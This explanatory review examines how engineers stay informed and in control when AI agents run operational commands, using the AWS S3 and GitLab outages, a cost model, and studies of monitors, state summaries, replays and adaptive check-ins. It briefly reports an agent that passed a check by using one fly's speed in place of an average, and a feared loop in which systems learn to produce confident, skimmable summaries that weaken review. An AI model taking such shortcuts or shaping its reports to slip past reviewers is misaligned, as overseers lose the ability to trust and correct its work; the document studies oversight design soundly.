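On 28 February 2017, engineers were investigating why the billing system for S3, Amazon's online storage service, was running slowly. One of them followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that the engineer entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed far more servers than intended. These included servers for the index that records where every object in the affected region is stored, and for the subsystem that allocates space to new objects.

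Both had to restart completely, which took longer than expected. AWS had not fully restarted either of them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. S3 returned to normal a little over four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not properly update its public status page, because the page's administration tool depended on S3.

The engineer had permission and a written procedure, and presumably knew the system well. AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. That limit works equally well whether a person or an agent enters the number.

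On the evening of 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab, which hosts software projects, were dealing with heavy load on their database. The secondary copy had fallen too far behind the primary, so they had to erase it and copy everything from the primary again. The copying command hung without printing anything useful. This was normal, because the command waits silently for the primary to start sending data, but the engineers present didn't know that.

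At about 23:30, one of the engineers suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and erased the database directory again. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer thought they were on the secondary server but were on the primary. They noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

The regular backups were missing too. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and failed every time, and the mail server rejected the emails that should have reported the failures. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for unrelated testing. The site was down for about 18 hours, and the company permanently lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

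This case fits poorly with the idea that running commands keeps people informed. The engineers had been typing commands and reading raw output for hours, yet one of them was still wrong about which machine they were using. Close contact with the system probably helped them notice the mistake quickly, but not quickly enough, because the command could erase hundreds of gigabytes in a second or two.

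GitLab decided to put most of its effort into recovery rather than try to stop engineers from running dangerous commands, with hourly copies, backup monitoring and automated restore tests. It also planned to change the text at the start of each command line to show more clearly which machine it belonged to. Neither company reported how many similar commands its engineers had run without trouble, so a rate of human error can't be calculated from the incidents.

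### Comparing the costs

The choice between approving a command and running it can be written as a comparison of expected costs. An approver lets some harmful proposals through, and may later have to repair the system with a poor picture of it. An executor faces both of those costs, perhaps at a lower level, and adds slips and extra time. Per command, the expected costs are

Approving: *h*(1 − *dA*)*L* + *q* *KA*

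Running: *h*(1 − *dE*)*L* + *q* *KE* + *sL* + *t*

Running the command is therefore better when

*hL*(*dE* − *dA*) + *q*(*KA* − *KE*) > *sL* + *t*

The table defines the symbols and gives values for a frequent command that is easy to reverse and a rare one that is hard to reverse. All losses are in minutes of an engineer's time. Every value is an assumption except *dA*, the 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, and that rate may not apply to these commands.

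| Symbol | Meaning | Restarting a web service | Deleting old backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | Share of proposals that are harmful | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| *L* | Loss if a harmful command runs | 30 | 6,000 |
| *dA* | Share of harmful proposals an approver catches | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| *dE* | Share an executor catches | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *q* | Chance of a later takeover in which this command matters | 0.001 | 0.05 |
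| *KA* | Cost of that recovery for an approver | 15 | 90 |
| *KE* | Cost of that recovery for an executor | 10 | 30 |
| *s* | Added rate of slips when a person runs it | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| *t* | Added time | 0.5 | 5 |

For the restart, the left side is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01 minutes and the right side is 0.03 + 0.5 = 0.53 minutes. Running the command by hand takes about half a minute and saves about half a second. Even if the executor caught every harmful proposal, the time saved would be far less than the time spent.

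For the deletion, the left side is 9.84 + 3 = 12.84 minutes and the right side is 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. Running the deletion by hand is slightly better, but the result depends heavily on *dE*. Approval would be better if executors caught fewer than about 27 percent of harmful proposals.

A literature search found no direct measurement of *dE* for people who run an agent's commands. The nearest evidence, the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, gives no reason to think that people who run commands catch more errors than people who approve them. If *dE* equals *dA*, the left side for the deletion falls to 3 minutes, and approval clearly takes less time overall.

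It is common to argue that people should run the most dangerous commands themselves because so much is at stake. Grouping the terms that contain *L* shows when this is true:

*L*[*h*(*dE* − *dA*) − *s*] + *q*(*KA* − *KE*) > *t*

Higher stakes favour running commands by hand only if the extra harmful proposals the engineer catches that way outnumber the slips the engineer makes. With the values above, the engineer catches an extra 1.64 harmful proposals and makes one slip per thousand commands. If the engineer slipped once in 600 commands, the term in brackets would be negative, and a larger *L* would count against running commands by hand.

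An automated check further weakens the argument from vigilance. Suppose the check screens the agent's proposals first and catches 89 percent of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's did in the same test. The share of proposals that are harmful and reach a person drops from 0.01 to 0.0011, and the first term for the deletion drops from 9.84 minutes to 1.08. If the check also screens what the engineer types and catches slips equally well, the expected loss from slips drops from 6 minutes to 0.66. Assuming it catches slips equally well is generous, because a wrong number in an otherwise normal command, as at Amazon, may not look dangerous.

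The totals are then 1.08 + 3 = 4.08 minutes for approval and 0.66 + 5 = 5.66 minutes for having the person run the deletion, so approval has the lower total. Running the deletion would be worthwhile only if the experience saved the person more than about an hour and a half in a later recovery. So where an automated check catches more than a person does, the reasons to have the person run the commands are what they will remember and keeping credentials away from the agent.

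The inequality leaves out the value of withholding credentials from the agent, because it considers only commands that the agent proposes. An agent with permission to delete backups might also do so without asking. If withholding that permission prevented one loss of 6,000 minutes in every 1,000 such jobs, it would save an average of 6 minutes a job, enough to make running the deletion by hand the better option again. But a team that uses temporary credentials or a deployment system could get much of that benefit by having the human approve commands rather than run them.

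Judging each command separately can also overlook what engineers learn from running many of them. Nobody needs to remember one restart, but an engineer who goes a year without restarting anything may lose that broader knowledge.

### Conditions for running a command by hand

| | Points towards running it | Points towards approving it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Hard to undo, with limits that catch slips | Easy to undo |
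| Frequency | A few times a month | Many times a day |
| Likelihood of takeover | Someone may need to know about the change in an outage | Nobody is likely to need it |
| Legibility | The command shows what it will change | A script hides what it will change |
| Prior knowledge | The engineer can predict the result | The engineer has never used the tool |
| Time pressure | Planned work | The service is down |

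Moving the backups is a good task for the human to do by hand. The move is easy to undo, but it happens rarely, the command shows where the files are going, and somebody will have to find them if the database is lost. The main reason for the human to run the command is that it helps them remember the move. The experiment with moving boxes offers some support for this, since people who had helped carry out actions recovered sooner after a failure.

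The commands need to be readable because a person learns as little from running an opaque command as from approving one. Before running `./prune-backups.sh`, an engineer could have the agent write out the deletions file by file, or could list the backups and choose which to keep.

The effect of prior knowledge is harder to judge. People who know little can't predict what a command will do, and are probably more likely to get it wrong. In the Python experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, people with low starting scores understood each topic less with the AI model than without it, while those with high starting scores did not show this loss. An engineer who is new to a tool has the most to learn from using it, but a test server would be a better place to start than a production database.

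Under time pressure, delays do more harm and slips are probably more common. The engineer at GitLab erased the wrong directory late in the evening, after hours of trouble. If a restart is likely to bring a failed service back, approving it makes more sense than logging in to type the command. But an outage is also when the operator most needs to know what has just changed.

### What people choose to do themselves

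People don't necessarily divide their work this way when they can choose. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, had 73 students carry out sixteen tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user, in a web application for managing posts and users. One group used only the ordinary pages. A second could also ask an AI assistant to do any task, and a third had the same choice but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

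The researchers found no significant relationship between how risky an operation was and how much students used the assistant, although they had expected less use for riskier operations. Students sent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, about the same as for reading records, and 0.25 per update task. Differences between students mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in use. Some students who were told to rely on the assistant hardly used it.

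Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive. A count of messages can't show whether students worded deletion requests more carefully or checked the results afterwards. The application was also built for the experiment, so a mistaken deletion would have had no consequences for the students.

Students told to rely on the assistant clicked about six times per task, against ten for those without it, but the average task times were nearly the same, at 47 and 48 seconds. Delegation may therefore save almost no time on small tasks on a well-designed page, which would favour doing them by hand. It is more likely to save time on a repair that takes ten minutes in a cloud portal.

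Users may not hesitate to delegate a deletion, so Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews, confirmations and undo into the assistant. For the same reason, a team that wants people to run certain commands should probably list those commands in advance, as Grigorev did with Terraform, and withhold the permissions the agent would need to run them.

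## Keeping operators informed while agents act

An engineer can run only a few of an agent's commands by hand before delegation stops being worthwhile. For the commands the agent runs, a team can try to restore some of what the engineer has lost, such as the habit of predicting results or seeing what changed. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from aircraft, drone and ship simulators, and researchers have tested few of them with AI agents.

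### Predicting the result first

Before moving 60 GB of backups to a 500 GB volume, an agent could ask the engineer how full the volume will be afterwards. The engineer would have to look up how much data is already on the volume, add 60 GB and divide by 500 GB. They would type "86 percent" and see the real figure when the move finished. Answering makes the engineer predict the result, as they normally would if they ran the command by hand. This takes perhaps half a minute, which is too long to do for every command.

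Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend a similar measure, in which users record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts people who would otherwise accept an answer automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews evidence that forcing functions reduced people's bias towards AI advice in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who least enjoy effortful thinking.

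The same review cites a study in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered the AI's recommendations. That is encouraging, but these experiments mostly tested whether people followed bad advice, whereas the engineer is trying to learn about a server. In Sankaranarayanan's study, the closest test with code, novices who had to explain AI-written code repaired it almost as often as those who had written their own.

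How much the engineer learns from making a prediction also depends on the question. If the agent asked only about the main disk, the engineer could correctly answer "58 percent" and learn nothing about the second volume.

### Showing what changed

A list of commands leaves the engineer to work out their combined effect. A state summary instead compares the server before and after the job:

| | Before the clean-up | After the clean-up |
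|---|---|---|
| Main disk | 94 percent full | 58 percent full |
| Second volume | 74 percent full | 86 percent full |
| Where new backups go | Main disk | Second volume, through a link at the old path |
| Room for more backups | 2 nights | 14 nights |

The table restores the output the engineer would have seen, and its last row also gives them the projection. Software can fill in the table by recording the state before and after the job, so the engineer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The table takes a few seconds to read, though Bainbridge's worry that people forget what they can read without effort applies here too.

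In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) tested a similar idea on 35 members of the public. Participants watched a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 25 miles of their ship. Five times in each fifteen-minute session, the screen went blank for thirty seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. One group had a table that listed each significant change as it happened. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

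People with the table reported changes 57 percent faster than people with only the map, and missed none. Another group saw a red marker on each aircraft that had changed, but no description of the change. They missed few changes but made the most errors, because they often had to guess what had happened. A notice that an agent "modified 3 settings" would similarly leave an engineer guessing what had changed.

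The experimenters had decided in advance which changes were significant. A team would have to do the same for its servers, and it could easily leave out a fact such as the location of the backups.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that many designs start from what the system can easily display. They describe a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh want designers to pick out the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act.

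One example comes from a biology laboratory that tests agents on videos of fruit flies. An agent had to label when each leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the researcher said this plot could miss an indexing error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

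In another task, an agent was asked to find the average speed of a group of flies. It used the speed of just one fly, and by chance the answer was close enough to pass. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked. A state summary can likewise look correct while hiding how the agent got there, so the engineer still needs the full record of commands when something looks odd.

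Researchers have begun to measure how well such displays work with agents. *Vibe-GUIDE* randomly assigned 16 developers to use a coding agent with or without a graph of its changes, then compared how well the two groups understood the project. *AgentGUI* (2026) timed eight people as they answered questions about what an agent had done. With so few participants, these experiments could reliably detect only large benefits. *AgentGUI* also let participants look up the answers, so it measured how easily they could find information rather than what they already knew.

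### Catching up after an absence

Operators who have been away have reason to be wary of relying on recordings of an agent's work. St. John and colleagues gave one group a button that replayed the missed period at twenty times normal speed. This group took an average of 32 seconds to report each change that had occurred during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 10 seconds for people with the table. They also reported only half of those changes, yet they kept using the replay about 30 times a session. St. John and colleagues think people overestimate how much they notice when they watch events unfold.

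That replay did not mark any events or let people choose which ones to watch. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to fix this with a timeline that bookmarked each event. Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. They left six times, for about two minutes each, to do another task in the next room. When they returned, one group had only the ordinary displays and message history. A second group could select a bookmark to see the map as it had been at that moment, and a third could also play an animation.

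Students with either aid detected 90 percent of events, compared with 75 percent for students without one, but Scott and colleagues describe this difference only as a trend. The aids did not significantly shorten recovery. Scott and colleagues report significantly better decisions on simple problems, but the result (*p* = 0.102) narrowly missed even their lenient threshold of 0.10.

The aids made no significant difference to decision quality on complex problems. In one of them, a threat had appeared on a drone's route and had been drifting south while the student was away. The student needed to know about the drift to see that the drone should go around the north side. An engineer looking at the second volume would similarly need to know that backups had recently started going there.

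Several students found the timeline cluttered, so Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events that matter to the task. This would make the timeline quicker to read, but if the task is to free space on the main disk, the filter could hide events on a second volume.

*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) credits both aids with helping people recover awareness, but nine students are too few to establish this. A later experiment gives somewhat better support. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, people in a simulated drone mission recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately when they had an aid.

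People seem to use agent timelines mainly to answer questions they already have. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that users of its display typically started with an overview, found the relevant part of the agent's work and then looked at the details. They did not try to reconstruct the whole run. This approach works well for an engineer who wonders why a backup failed, but not for one who doesn't know that the previous release is missing.

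Operators who have been away longer may need a different record. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye et al., 2026) presents an overview designed for developers who return to a project after several days. The overview shows the decisions waiting for them and keeps a history of failed and successful approaches. When an engineer takes over from an agent, that history could keep them from repeating a repair the agent had already tried.

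### Turns of manual work

An engineer could also do some of the agent's jobs by hand on a schedule. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulator. In three thirty-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while also watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines.

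In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, people took it over only if they had been detecting too few failures. The comparison groups never took it over. All the groups were poor at detecting failures during their first forty minutes with the automation. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

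That improvement took only ten minutes of manual work in ninety. The manual work seems to have restored the habit of checking the engines, but noticing that a monitor has failed is a much narrower task than knowing the state of a server. In Kaber and Endsley's later thirty-person experiment, the schedule of manual periods made little difference to awareness or performance.

If a clean-up takes an engineer twenty minutes by hand and five minutes with an agent, doing every fifth one by hand adds an average of three minutes per clean-up. The engineer may also notice earlier changes when working by hand, since listing the backup directory will show the link. Assigning manual work only to engineers who have been missing things would take less time, but the team would first have to measure what they miss.

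Simulated incidents let engineers practise taking over from an agent. A team breaks something on a realistic copy of the system, switches off the agent and has an engineer find and repair the fault. The drill takes a few hours and exercises the engineer's mental model and skill. Kalache recommends such drills, and nuclear operators train in simulators throughout their careers. The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues offers some support, because people who kept stabilising the system by hand got better at it. None of this evidence shows how much an occasional drill would help an engineer who otherwise relies on an agent.

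Restoring a real backup also keeps engineers informed about the live system. An engineer who restores last night's backup to a test server has to find out whether it exists and where it is. Doing this for the database server would have revealed the failed backups before the agent proposed deleting the old ones.

### Automation that responds to attention

Fixed schedules give manual work to people who are already alert. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tried to give people work only when they needed it. Fourteen professional air traffic controllers supervised highly automated traffic in two 45-minute simulations while electrodes recorded their brain activity.

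In one simulation, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, software calculated a vigilance score and adjusted the automation every five minutes. Controllers with low scores had to do more by hand, such as accepting aircraft and resolving predicted conflicts. The software also highlighted aircraft they had not looked at and prompted them with questions about the traffic.

| | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
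|---|---|---|
| Fall in vigilance from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Time in a state of low vigilance | 60 percent | 39 percent |

The controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation. Differences in reported workload and mind-wandering were not significant.

These vigilance figures are hard to interpret because Di Flumeri and colleagues judged the changes in automation by the same brain score that the software used to trigger them. They could not measure performance, since the highly automated version left the controllers almost nothing to do. They also did not test changing the automation at random times. The extra work might have helped whenever it came, as the ten-minute turn did in the flight simulator, in which case the electrodes would be unnecessary.

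An agent could use clicks and reading times to judge whether operators are paying attention. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that users can feel attentive, and behave as if they are evaluating the work, without scrutinising the parts that need human judgement. A change that improves results may also leave people less informed. Hinss and colleagues describe adaptive drone-control systems that improved performance while reducing situation awareness.

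### Adjusting how often the agent asks

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that adapts to a developer's decisions. They first surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had been programming for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs passing review, and twelve about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

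Hedwig first checks each proposed action against fixed rules, such as a ban on changing files in a production folder. A statistical model then scores the action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect and whether the developer has approved similar ones. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig listed them for later inspection. When an action scored below 0.20, Hedwig waited for the developer. The model updates after each decision, so five approvals for one file make later check-ins about that file less likely.

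The agent can also pause on its own to offer the developer a choice between designs. This interrupts the developer but gives back some of the decisions they had delegated.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total, using invented approval histories. Another AI model judged which changes needed a check-in. With a cautious history, Hedwig stopped for all four changes judged to need a check-in and for two others, while Claude Code, following written instructions, stopped for only two of the four. With a permissive history, Hedwig stopped four times unnecessarily and Claude Code never did. These were single runs with no human users, so they don't show whether developers understood more.

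Hedwig's rule for inferring what developers want could reduce their understanding of the agent's work. The rule treats an approval rate of 90 percent or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve 93 to 97 percent of its requests, though these rates are not directly comparable with Hedwig's. Developers who approve nearly everything because they are tired may welcome fewer interruptions, but they will also see less of what the agent does.

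### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because prolonged use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and skill needed to supervise it. Companies may then treat a tired person's approvals as evidence of success and train their systems on them. The systems would learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop and do not measure it.

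They sort their remedies into six groups:

- **Strategic friction** makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking what evidence would change their mind.
- **Decision design** limits what needs approval and lets people review a whole unit of work at once.
- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs of declining attention, such as shorter reviews of more complex work.
- **Training and exercises** include regular work without AI.
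- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, rotation and sharing long tasks between people.
- **Role design** separates the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, and removes targets that reward volume.

Monitoring can include planted errors, known as canaries, to test whether a reviewer is still catching problems. Anthropic's test with planted commands worked similarly. A team could give a reviewer a break after a missed canary, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on it.

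Passi and Singh help explain why products contain so few of these remedies. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe its work and can control it. Builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh want builders to provide that account, and employers to give people the time, training and authority to act on it. Passi also co-wrote the Mitchell paper and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the three works are not fully independent.

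Much of the evidence still comes from older automation:

| Measure | What it restores | Where people have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting first | An expectation to compare with the result | Decisions with AI advice |
| Summaries of changes | Sight of the result | A naval simulation and small tests of agent displays |
| Replays and timelines | The order of events | Naval and drone simulations, with some use of agent timelines |
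| Turns of manual work | The habit of checking | A flight simulation |
| Attention-based automation | Involvement when vigilance falls | An air-traffic simulation |
| Simulated incidents | Mental model and skill | Mainly training for control rooms |
| Adaptive check-ins | Some of the decisions | An AI agent with invented users |

Approval prompts that show a command's effects have stronger evidence for use with agents than most of these measures, because Hossain and colleagues tested the prompts on people judging agents' requests.

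One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are overstated and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise while a plan is still unfolding. They also cite users' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This is weak evidence about experienced engineers, and the nuclear crews at Halden performed no worse with more automation. The objection may be right for trained people who keep watching, but it is less convincing for someone who returns to a one-line report.

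Another objection is that better tools and fuller records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong, people rarely study them closely, and no display prevents fatigue or gives an unqualified reviewer the necessary expertise. The table of aircraft changes suggests that a good tool can help more than they imply, at least when its designers know what to include. An engineer would still have to read the table and know enough to act on it.

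The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this objection relies on future advances, and that training on people's preferences can reward fluent, agreeable answers over careful ones. Even with perfect alignment, people would still need some awareness if they had to take over whenever the agent was unavailable.
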